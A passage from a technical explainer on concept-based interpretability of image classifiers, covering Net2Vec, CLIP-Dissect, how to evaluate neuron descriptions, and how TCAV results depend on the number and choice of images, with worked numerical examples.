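Fong and Vedaldi address weak matches by combining units. For a given concept, their method, Net2Vec, learns one weight for each unit in a layer. At each position, it adds the weights of all units that exceed their 0.5% threshold and includes the position in the concept's predicted mask if the sum is positive. Suppose one unit responds to horses and dogs and another only to dogs. With weights of 1 and −2, the sum is 1 for horses and −1 for dogs, so the combination detects only horses, which neither unit does alone.

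The learned weights resemble a CAV, but Net2Vec trains them on pixel labels and uses the same weight for a unit at every position. Fong and Vedaldi trained them on one part of Broden and measured the IoU on another. For a fair comparison, they also chose the best single unit on the training part. Combinations of units were better on average for every type of concept, and up to four times better for some colours.

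The Net2Vec paper then tested how many of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units each type of concept needs. For predicting masks, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For deciding only whether an image contains a concept, most types stopped improving at about 50 units, and scenes at about 15. These are averages, so a particular object may need more or fewer. Later work, including *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), uses a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 units as a baseline.

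Net2Vec shows how the network encodes horses, but it does not tell a user what unit 225 does. Mu and Andreas took the opposite approach in 2020 by keeping the single unit and combining the words. Their compositional explanations join Broden's labels with "and", "or" and "not", and score each formula by its IoU. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, of which 45 lie on horses and 40 on dogs, and Broden marks 200 horse pixels and 150 dog pixels in total:

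| Name | In both masks | In at least one mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 45 | 255 | 0.18 |
| Dog | 40 | 210 | 0.19 |
| Horse or dog | 85 | 365 | 0.23 |

Network Dissection would call this unit "dog" and leave out the horses. The formula is more accurate, and "not" can make a name more specific, as in "water and not blue".

With 1,197 concepts, there are 715,806 pairs joined by "or", so a program cannot try every longer formula and instead extends only the best few short ones. Longer formulas also have an unfair advantage, because adding words gives the search more chances to fit the data. "Horse or dog or sofa" may have a slightly higher IoU than "horse or dog" just because a few active pixels happened to fall on a sofa. Longer formulas still cannot name concepts that Broden lacks.

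### Names without pixel labels

Drawing masks for a new list of concepts takes a lot of work. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, replaces the human labels with scores from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors that are close together if the text fits the image, so it can score how well any word fits any unlabelled image.

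The user supplies a probe dataset of unlabelled images and a list of words. The network under study gives one activation per image for the unit, for example the average of its activation map. CLIP gives one score per image for each word. The program then looks for the word whose scores best match the unit's activations:

| Image | Unit's activation | CLIP score for "zebra" | CLIP score for "grass" |
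|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this made-up example, the unit's activations have a correlation of 0.99 with the scores for "zebra" and 0.16 with those for "grass", so the unit's name is "zebra". CLIP-Dissect normally uses a different measure, which gives higher scores to words that fit the images that activate the unit most, and lower scores to words that also fit most other images.

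The word list can be far longer than Broden's. The accompanying software, *CLIP dissect*, uses lists of 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 common English words. Users can easily add technical terms from medicine or manufacturing by supplying their own list in a plain text file, although CLIP may match these terms to images poorly if they were rare in its training data.

Without masks, a unit's name depends on CLIP's scores for whole images. If zebras and savannah always appear together, these scores cannot show which one the unit responds to. Network Dissection can distinguish them because it checks where in the image the unit is active. CLIP is also a neural network, so a wrong name may come from CLIP's mistakes rather than from the network under study.

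Other methods write a description instead of choosing from a word list. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, passes the image regions where a unit is most active to a captioning model trained on descriptions that people wrote for such regions. A second model estimates how common each description is, so that MILAN can choose a specific phrase over one that would fit almost any unit. It can produce phrases that no word list contains, such as "the top edge of round objects". But it uses only the regions with the highest activations, and a fluent phrase can sound convincing even when it describes only a few of them.

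### How to test a description

Researchers have tested these names in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that most of the tests have the same structure. Each compares, image by image, how active the unit is with how far the description applies. The second measure can come from labelled data, human raters or another model. It can also come from an image generator, which makes new pictures from the description so the tester can check whether they activate the unit.

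The methods differ in the formula they use to compare the lists. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit that responds only to pets. The probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit activates on exactly the images that show pets. Recall, the share of the unit's active images that fit the description, is the same for "pet" and "animal", because every active image shows an animal. Precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit, is the same for "pet" and "dog", because every image of a dog activates the unit. Of the three measures, only IoU scores the correct description above all others.

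The researchers turned this into two tests for the formulas. One test removes half of a correct description's labels at random, which makes the description too specific. The other adds labels to images where they don't belong, which makes it too general. A reliable formula should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines recall and precision) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

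One of the formulas that failed is the difference between the unit's mean activation on images that fit the description and its mean on all others. It failed because it can stay almost the same when half of the labels are missing. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten images of pets and 0 on 990 other images. With correct labels, the difference is 1. If five of the ten pet labels are missing, the mean for the labelled images is still 1 and the mean for the rest rises only to 5 / 995 = 0.005, so the difference is 0.995. IoU would drop from 1 to 0.5.

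These results weaken much of the earlier human evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that showing people the images that most activate a unit and asking whether a phrase fits them measures only recall. The 71% for Network Dissection's names at conv5 comes from such a test. If a unit responded only to pets, workers could have accepted "animal" without seeing the bears and flamingos that don't activate it. Network Dissection's own score, IoU, passes both tests, so in this respect it is stricter than the human check meant to validate it.

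A score must pass the two tests, but it can still be unreliable in other ways. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a description on different images from those used to find it. Network Dissection picks the best of 1,197 names and reports its IoU on the same images, which tends to make the score too high. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this by splitting Broden into two parts.

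## What data does each method need, and how many images are enough?

TCAV can give a plausible result from 30 images of a concept, and ACE from 50 images of a class. Network Dissection uses tens of thousands of images in which people have marked concepts. These are the numbers researchers have used, not general minimums. The number needed varies with the network, the layer and the concept.

| Method | Images | Labels | Number in the original work | Access to the network |
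|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concept set, random sets, class images | One per image: concept or random | 30 per concept for "dumbbell" | Activations, gradients |
| Concept activation regions | Images with and without the concept, class images | One per image | 200 with and 200 without the concept | Activations |
| ACE | Class images, random sets | No concept labels | 50 per class | Activations, gradients |
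| Factorisation | Class images | No concept labels | 16,000 (presumably crops) per class in the comparison by Fel and colleagues | Activations; class scores or gradients to measure importance |
| Network Dissection | Broden | Mostly pixel labels | 63,305 | Activations |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any unlabelled images | A list of words | 3,000 to 20,000 words in the software's lists | Activations |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | Images with class labels, and concept images if there are any | One per concept image, or text | One text per concept if there are no concept images | Activations |

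Sparse autoencoders need the same kind of data as factorisation methods. Every method in the table needs activations, so none of them works for someone who can only send images to an online service and read the class scores.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV with 30 images per concept and found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had suspected this because a picture generated to represent the network's dumbbell class included an arm holding the dumbbell. The test shows that 30 images can be enough to detect a strong, expected effect, but a weaker effect may need more. Ghorbani and colleagues write that TCAV works well with 10 to 20 examples per concept and cite the TCAV paper for this, although the small-set test in that paper used 30.

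Ghorbani and colleagues found that 50 photographs per class gave ACE enough examples, possibly because the concepts appear in so many of them. A sample that small can miss a rare concept. If a watermark appears in 2% of a class's photographs, there is a 36% chance that a random 50 will include no watermark. A larger sample would include some, but ACE would probably still discard them because its thresholds for keeping a cluster rise with the number of photographs.

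A unit's IoU with a rare Broden concept can depend on as few as ten photographs, even though the dataset is large. Broden is also a common source of concept sets for TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau say a typical Broden concept has about 50 images, but in the counts by Bau and colleagues, scenes are the only category that averages fewer than 100 images per concept.

### Why a perfect separation proves nothing

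Small concept sets are risky because a layer usually has far more activations than the user has images. In ResNet-50, layer2 produces 512 activation maps of 28 × 28, which flatten into 401,408 numbers, and a linear classifier for this layer has one weight for each.

Suppose the user has 50 concept images and 50 random ones. A classifier separates them perfectly if it satisfies

*w* · *a* + *b* = 1 for every concept image, and *w* · *a* + *b* = −1 for every random image.

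This gives 100 equations with 401,409 unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions unless the activations are related in an unusual way, such as when the same photograph is in both sets.

This holds whatever the images show. If someone tossed a coin for each of 100 arbitrary photographs and called the heads a "concept", a plane could still separate heads from tails without error. A plane in a space with *d* axes can separate any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points, apart from special arrangements such as three points on a line. Averaging each map of layer2 to a single number leaves 512 axes, still more than enough to separate 100 images. Even with 1,026 images, a plane could separate half of all possible labellings.

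Accuracy on the images used to fit the classifier is therefore no evidence that the layer distinguishes the concept, so the user needs to test the classifier on other images. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set. With 30 concept images and 30 random ones, that means 45 images for training and 15 for testing. A classifier trained on a meaningless concept would label at least 12 of the 15 correctly about 1.8% of the time, so 12 correct is fairly good evidence that the layer distinguishes the concept. But the classifier's true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. If a user tries 20 meaningless concepts, there is also a 30% chance that at least one of the classifiers will label 12 or more images correctly.

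The two sets in this test should be similar in size. Schnoor and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one set is much larger. With 30 concept images and 300 random ones, a classifier that labels every image "random" is right 91% of the time.

A good result on new images shows that the layer distinguishes the concept, but not that the class score depends on it. To test that dependence, the user compares the concept's TCAV scores with the scores obtained when sets of random images replace the concept images.

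### More random images make the CAV more stable

Since many planes separate the same images, the CAV depends on the classifier and on which random images the user draws. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the effect of the draw by keeping the concept set fixed and increasing the number of random images, *N*, from 10 to 300. For each *N* they computed 50 CAVs, each with a new draw from a pool of 1,000 images. They defined the variability of the CAV as the sum of the variances of its coordinates across the 50 vectors, which is zero only if all 50 are the same. They repeated the procedure ten times.

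The main image experiment used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in two layers of ResNet-50. The researchers also tested three other image classifiers, as well as networks for text, for tables, and for images combined with text. They concluded that the variability falls roughly as 1/*N* in every case.

They also proved this for CAVs from logistic regression. Let *v*(*N*) be the CAV computed with *N* random images, and *v*(∞) the CAV that an unlimited supply would give. As *N* grows, the distribution of

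√*N* × (*v*(*N*) − *v*(∞))

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance Σ. The covariance of the CAV itself is then about Σ/*N*. Ten times as many random images cut the variance to a tenth, and the typical error to about a third. The proof assumes, among other things, that random images lie on all sides of the concept set's mean in activation space. It also describes what happens when *N* becomes very large, so it cannot show by itself that the rule holds for 10 to 300 images.

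The experiments support the rule much better for some ways of computing a CAV than for others. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to each set of measurements, where *b* is the variability that remains however large *N* becomes. For layer2 of ResNet-50, their curves give these values:

| Random images | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
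|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

If variability fell exactly as 1/*N*, going from 10 to 300 images would divide it by 30. In the fitted curves, it is divided by 21 for the difference of means, by 7 for logistic regression, and by only 1.6 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine is the default in the original TCAV software, so someone who uses that software and adds random images may reduce the variability very little. The fitted curves don't show why, but one possible reason is that the software fits the support vector machine with a randomised algorithm, which can give different results even for the same images.

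### Why the TCAV score may stay unstable

A concept sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a gradient. The random images don't affect the gradient, so the variance of the sensitivity also falls as 1/*N*. The variance of the TCAV score behaves differently because the score only counts the signs of the sensitivities.

Suppose the random draw adds an error to each sensitivity, and that the error has a standard deviation of 2/√*N*. For three images with different true sensitivities, the sign comes out negative this often:

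| True sensitivity | Negative with 100 random images | Negative with 400 random images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.2 | 16% of runs | 2% of runs |
| 0 | 50% of runs | 50% of runs |

The first image is never a problem, and more random images solve the problem for the second. For the third, whose sensitivity is exactly zero, more random images make the error smaller, but it is still as likely to be negative as positive. Few images will have a sensitivity of exactly zero, but those very close to it behave the same way until *N* is extremely large.

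These errors don't cancel out across the class, because all of its images share one CAV. In a set of 50 zebra photographs, for example, 35 might have clearly positive sensitivities, 5 clearly negative ones and 10 borderline ones. If the borderline images change sign together, the TCAV score is 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The standard deviation is then 0.1, whatever the number of random images.

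Wenkmann and Garreau observed this levelling off in many of their experiments, though the amount of remaining variation differed a lot. For the three textures in layer2 of ResNet-50, with logistic regression, their fitted curve gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 10 random images and 0.04 with 300, and it never falls below 0.037. That is small enough to ignore for a concept with a score of 0.9. But in a network that predicts income from census data, the scores for the concept "female" had a standard deviation of at least 0.23 when the CAVs came from a support vector machine, so a single run gives very little information about that concept.

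### How to divide 2,000 random images

Averaging the scores of several runs makes the result more stable even when larger random sets don't. If *s* runs use separate random images, the variance of their mean score is the variance of a single score divided by *s*. Wenkmann and Garreau divided a fixed total of 2,000 random images into *s* equal sets and found that the mean score became more stable as *s* increased.

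Their fitted curve for layer2 gives an idea of the gain. The first row goes beyond the 300 images for which they had measurements:

| Runs | Random images per run | Standard deviation of one score | Standard deviation of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.005 |

Twenty runs of 100 images give a mean score about four times as stable as one run with all 2,000. Using 200 runs makes the mean more stable still, but requires fitting ten times as many classifiers.

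Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend that users who want a stable TCAV score average several runs, each with a modest number of random images. For users who need the CAV itself, for instance to remove a bias from a network, they recommend computing a single CAV as a difference of means, using as many random images as possible. They add that the best numbers have to be worked out again for another network, layer or software version.

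With more runs, even trivially small differences from 0.5 can also become statistically significant, as in the earlier example, and every run still uses the same concept images.

### What α-TCAV changes

Schnoor and colleagues question dividing the available images among several runs. They agree that averaging the runs reduces the variance, but point out that each run then has fewer images and a noisier CAV. Noisy CAVs often give the wrong sign, which pulls the mean score towards 0.5.

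Under their model, if a CAV computed from the whole budget would give an image a positive sensitivity 98% of the time, dividing the budget among 20 runs lowers this to 67% per run, and among 200 runs to 56%. The average over 200 runs is very stable, but it makes a concept with a consistent effect look almost neutral. The two papers are therefore compatible. Wenkmann and Garreau study how to make the score vary less, whereas Schnoor and colleagues also study how far it is from the value an exact CAV would give.

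Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the images for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. For each class image, it divides the sensitivity *S* by its standard deviation τ, which measures how much *S* would change with a new draw of concept and random images. The image then contributes

Φ(κ × *S*/τ)

to the score, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number κ controls how steeply it rises. The α-TCAV score is the average of these contributions over the class images.

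Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, each contribution is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, provided that the errors follow a normal distribution and the user has no prior expectation. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of *s* ordinary runs, and its variance is no larger. For five runs, κ is 0.5:

| *S*/τ | Ordinary TCAV | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 |
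|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

When *S*/τ changes from −0.2 to 0.2, ordinary TCAV goes from 0 to 1, whereas the smooth versions barely change. Smoothing reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, its contribution with κ = 1 is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, however many images the user has. The standard deviation of that contribution is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary count.

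Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on photographs of birds, with ten attributes as concepts, ten species as classes and a ResNet-18 whose convolutional layers they left unchanged. They used budgets of 40, 160 and 400 images and drew new images 250 times for each setting. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. The version that imitates five runs varied the least and had almost the same mean as the five runs. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so α-TCAV offers little to a user who only wants to know which concepts matter most, but it is more useful for judging how certain a score near 0.5 is.

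### The concept set limits what random images can do

Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/*N* rule treats the concept images as fixed. This suits the usual case, where random images are plentiful and concept images are scarce, but the rule doesn't account for the error that comes from having only a few concept images.

For a CAV computed as a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues' formula includes both sources of error:

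covariance of the CAV = Σ(concept) / *n*(concept) + Σ(random) / *n*(random)

Here each Σ describes how much the activations vary within a group, and each *n* is the number of images in that group. As the number of random images grows, the second term disappears and the first stays the same. If both groups vary equally and we set their variance to 1, the formula gives:

| Concept images | Random images | Variance of the CAV |
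|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.037 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.034 |
| 60 | 300 | 0.020 |

Once the user has 300 random images, adding 30 concept images helps far more than adding 2,700 random ones. The exact numbers depend on the assumption that concept images and random images have equal variance. But images of a narrow concept, such as one kind of fabric, vary less than arbitrary photographs, so fewer are needed.

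In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the concept set by drawing smaller sets from a fixed pool. Larger sets made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, while the TCAV score again changed less predictably. A user can run a simple version of this test by halving the concept set and computing a CAV and a TCAV score from each half. If the results differ clearly, the set is too small or its images show more than one concept.

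The test cannot detect a fault that both halves share, and neither can any other stability check. In the bird experiment, some attributes were more common in certain species, so the CAV partly pointed towards those species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference direction that gave the species equal weight. Compared with this reference, the error of some smooth scores rose slightly as the budget grew. More images had made the CAV more precise but had not removed its bias towards those species.

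### Can words replace the concept images?

A user without concept images may be able to describe the concept in words instead. This requires a model such as CLIP, which CLIP-Dissect is built on. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that CLIP's image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space, typically with 512 dimensions. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as a concept direction for images encoded by CLIP.

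Early concept bottleneck models required every image to be labelled with concepts, according to *CLIP-QDA* (2023). Text vectors became popular as a way to build these models without that labelling. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) starts from a trained network and a bank of concept vectors. Each vector is either a CAV computed from example images or, when examples are hard to get, the output of CLIP's text encoder. The images for the CAVs can come from a different dataset than the classification images.

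The model projects an image's activations onto each concept vector to get one number per concept. A simple classifier then predicts the class from these numbers. Suppose the concept vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for stripes and (0.8, −0.6) for dots. An image with activations (3, 4) gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for stripes and 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 for dots. If the zebra class has a weight of 2 for stripes and −1 for dots, the zebra score is 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10, all of it from stripes.

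This sum fully explains the new classifier, but the original network computed its class scores differently. Tan (2024) reports in *Explain via Any Concept* that bottleneck models of this kind classify less accurately than ordinary networks, so the concepts must leave out some of the information the original network used. The numbers may also not measure what their labels suggest. Researchers are still studying this problem, for example in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

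Text vectors are harder to use when the network to be explained is not CLIP. A vector of 512 numbers doesn't fit a layer with 401,408 activations. Even if the lengths matched, the axes would have different meanings, because the two networks learned them separately. One solution is to use CLIP to select the concept images. For the concept "striped", CLIP scores a large collection of unlabelled photographs against the word, and the user computes an ordinary CAV from the network's activations on the highest-scoring ones. This CAV is in the activation space of the network being explained, but any wrongly selected photographs will affect it.

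Another solution is to run images through both models and fit a linear map from the network's activations to CLIP's space. The problem is again too many weights. A map from 401,408 activations to 512 numbers has about 206 million weights, so it can reproduce CLIP's vectors perfectly for any small collection of images and still be wrong for new ones. A later layer, averaged to 2,048 numbers, needs only about a million weights, but the user would still want many more than 2,048 images.

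Translation also cannot supply a distinction that the network never learned. If CLIP separates striped from chequered fabric but the network treats them alike, the text vector still gives the user a direction called "stripes". The same problem can occur within CLIP. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) warns that CLIP's image encoder may not distinguish concepts well if they were written without regard to it. Its method instead starts by finding patterns in CLIP's image vectors, then has a multimodal language model describe the images in which each pattern is strongest.

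A user who has concept images can hold some back to test whether the layer recognises the concept. If the concept is defined only by a word, the user still has to collect and label a few images for this test.

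## Does the choice of images change the explanation?

Two users who explain the same network with different images can reach very different conclusions, even if both have plenty of images. Part of the difference is random error, which comes from chance in sampling the images. This error shrinks as the sets grow, as Wenkmann and Garreau showed for random sets. The rest is systematic error, which comes from something all the images in a set share, so adding more images of the same kind does not reduce it.

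Suppose a user illustrates "stripes" only with zebras, tigers and striped cats, and contrasts them with random photographs, 10% of which show animals. Suppose also that stripes add 1 to the activation of unit 1, and that an animal adds 1 to the activation of unit 2. The correct direction for stripes is (1, 0), but the difference between the means of the two sets is (1, 0.9), which points almost as much towards animals as towards stripes. If unit 2 varies between images with a standard deviation of 1 and the random set is very large, the CAV's value for unit 2 behaves like this:

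| Concept images | Correct value | Expected estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Adding more photographs of striped animals makes the user more certain of the wrong direction. If a "dog" score depends only on unit 2, its TCAV score for "stripes" will be 1 and will pass the significance test. To remove the error, the user could contrast striped animals with unstriped ones, or add enough photographs of striped shirts and awnings that animals are as rare in the concept set as in the random set.

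### One network, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only the probe dataset. The network was a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are included in Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

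They compared Network Dissection, CAVs and a simple baseline. The baseline is a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in an image, with a penalty that favours short lists of concepts. These were its most important concepts for four of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
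| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Conference room | Swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | Bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a user who had only Pascal might conclude too readily that the network recognises cornfields by dogs. The two datasets also show the same kind of scene differently. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole bedroom.

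For the CAVs, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images. They measured how well each CAV detects its concept by the AUC, the chance that it ranks an image with the concept above one without it. The average was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, so both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well. They then compared each concept's ADE20k and Pascal CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). The similarity reached 0.27 for "ceiling" but was slightly negative for "rock". Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero, so on average the two CAVs for a concept had very little in common.

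This doesn't have to mean that the network represents ceilings in two unrelated ways. A classifier's weights also cancel signals unrelated to the concept, and those signals differ between Pascal and ADE20k. The pattern-based CAVs of Pahde and colleagues address this problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than the TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show how many conclusions about classes would change.

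The supplement describes a way to check how well a probe dataset suits a network. The researchers reset the final layer in a copy of the network and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained copy matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. A similar test on a bird classifier, with probe images from the same collection as the training images, gave 89.3%. The researchers treat these percentages as upper limits on how much an explanation based on that probe dataset can account for. Some of the gap between ADE20k and Pascal may reflect dataset size, since ADE20k has about 54 images per scene class and Pascal about 28. The check needs no concept labels, so a user can run it before paying for them.

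### When the right word is missing

Network Dissection gave 123 units of the scene network a name with both datasets. The main paper counts 60 units whose two names were very different, and the supplement counts 69. Some examples, with the IoU in brackets:

| Unit | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.08) | Potted plant (0.19) |
| 386 | Autobus (0.07) | Bus (0.20) |
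| 239 | Pool table (0.07) | Horse (0.17) |
| 257 | Tent (0.04) | Bus (0.28) |
| 384 | Washer (0.04) | Bicycle (0.20) |

Unit 257 probably responds to buses, since an IoU of 0.28 is high for this method. ADE20k has a label for buses, "autobus", but "tent" scored higher. One possible reason is that buses are rare in ADE20k. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, so if buses covered only 0.02%, even a unit that marked every bus pixel would have an IoU of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. A dataset with very few examples of a concept therefore has almost the same effect as one that has no label for it, and the user can't tell from the result that this has happened.

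Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these units simply respond to two things, such as tents and buses. They rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both names. However, the check depends on both datasets using the same words. For every unit named "bus" with Pascal but something else with ADE20k, the score for "bus" in ADE20k is exactly 0. This is presumably because ADE20k labels buses "autobus", so the zeros do not show that the units ignore buses.

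A more recent method, from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), measures how stable a unit's name is by drawing many samples from the probe dataset, with replacement, and naming the unit again for each one. This gives each name a probability, which the method uses to build a set of candidates intended to include the right one with a guaranteed probability. This would help with unit 257 in ADE20k, where "tent" barely passed the threshold and might not be chosen in many of the samples. But resampling measures only random error, because every sample comes from the same dataset and will contain no buses if the dataset has none.

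### When every class image has the same background

Concept discovery can only find patterns that the class images contain. ACE would probably return sleeping people and pets as concepts if it were given Pascal's bedroom images, whereas ADE20k's bedroom images would give it more lamps and curtains to find.

A background shared by the images can also end up in the same concept as the object. In the earlier example of rabbit patches, NMF could separate fur, (2, 1, 0), from grass, (0, 1, 3), because some patches contained only one. In late layers, each activation depends on a large part of the image, so the activation for a patch centred on the rabbit may also reflect the grass around it. If every patch contained equal amounts of both, all the activations would be multiples of (2, 2, 3), and a single concept would reconstruct them perfectly. A user who saw the matching patches might call this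 concept "rabbit", even though it also represents grass.

With the class weights from that example, each unit of the merged concept contributes 5 to the rabbit score, which hides that fur contributes 7 and grass −2. A thousand more photographs of rabbits on grass would give the same result, but a few of rabbits on carpets could separate fur from grass.

### Are the concepts easier to detect than the class?

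Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can detect beds at least as easily as bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a linear classifier for each concept to the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They compared how well these classifiers detected the concepts with how well the explained networks recognised their classes. Their measure, normalised average precision, is high if a classifier ranks images with the concept above the others, and adjusts for how common the concept is.

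| Concepts and classes | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They also examined explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which writes a class prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to detect than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder to detect: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by screen doors, since it can barely detect them.

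Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The rule is probably too strict, because several weak signs can together identify a class reliably. If five independent signs are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The comparison between concept and class is also uneven, since the whole network was trained on scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of the finished network. A concept that is hard to detect is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

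### How many concepts can people use?

A large probe dataset also offers more concepts than a person can keep in mind. Network Dissection uses 1,197 and IBD uses 660. To find a practical limit, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers and showed each one type of explanation. Workers given concept explanations marked which concepts they could see in an image. The interface calculated a score for each of four scene classes from their answers, and the workers then guessed which class the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

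| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

In the last column, the prediction for the concept groups is the class with the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. The small lead of concepts over example images could be due to chance, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. The study also used only images for which a worker who marks every concept correctly would get the network's actual prediction from the explanation, so the task was easier than real use.

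The workers then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how many of the network's predictions each explained correctly. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32. This limit comes mostly from the workers' preferences, since the accuracy of predictions barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The results arguably favour 8, which gave the same accuracy in less than half the time. Most of the workers knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers might accept longer explanations.

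### A dataset with known answers

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a strange TCAV score comes from the network or from the method. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024, published 2025) therefore introduces Elements, a dataset of artificial images. Each image contains four objects, each with one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped). Size, brightness and position also vary. The classes are combinations of two or three concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and one image can belong to several classes.

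A network needs to detect all the colours, shapes and textures in the Elements images to classify them accurately, so the researchers know which concepts each class should depend on. Their six-layer network reached 99.98% accuracy. They can also generate any probe dataset, for example one with red objects only on the left. They used Elements and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to test how CAVs vary between layers, overlap with other concepts and depend on position.

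### Do CAVs from different layers agree?

Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs of two layers consistent if steps along them have the same effect on every image. Let *f* be the part of the network between the layers, *a*₁ and *a*₂ an image's activations in them, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the two CAVs. Consistency then means that

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

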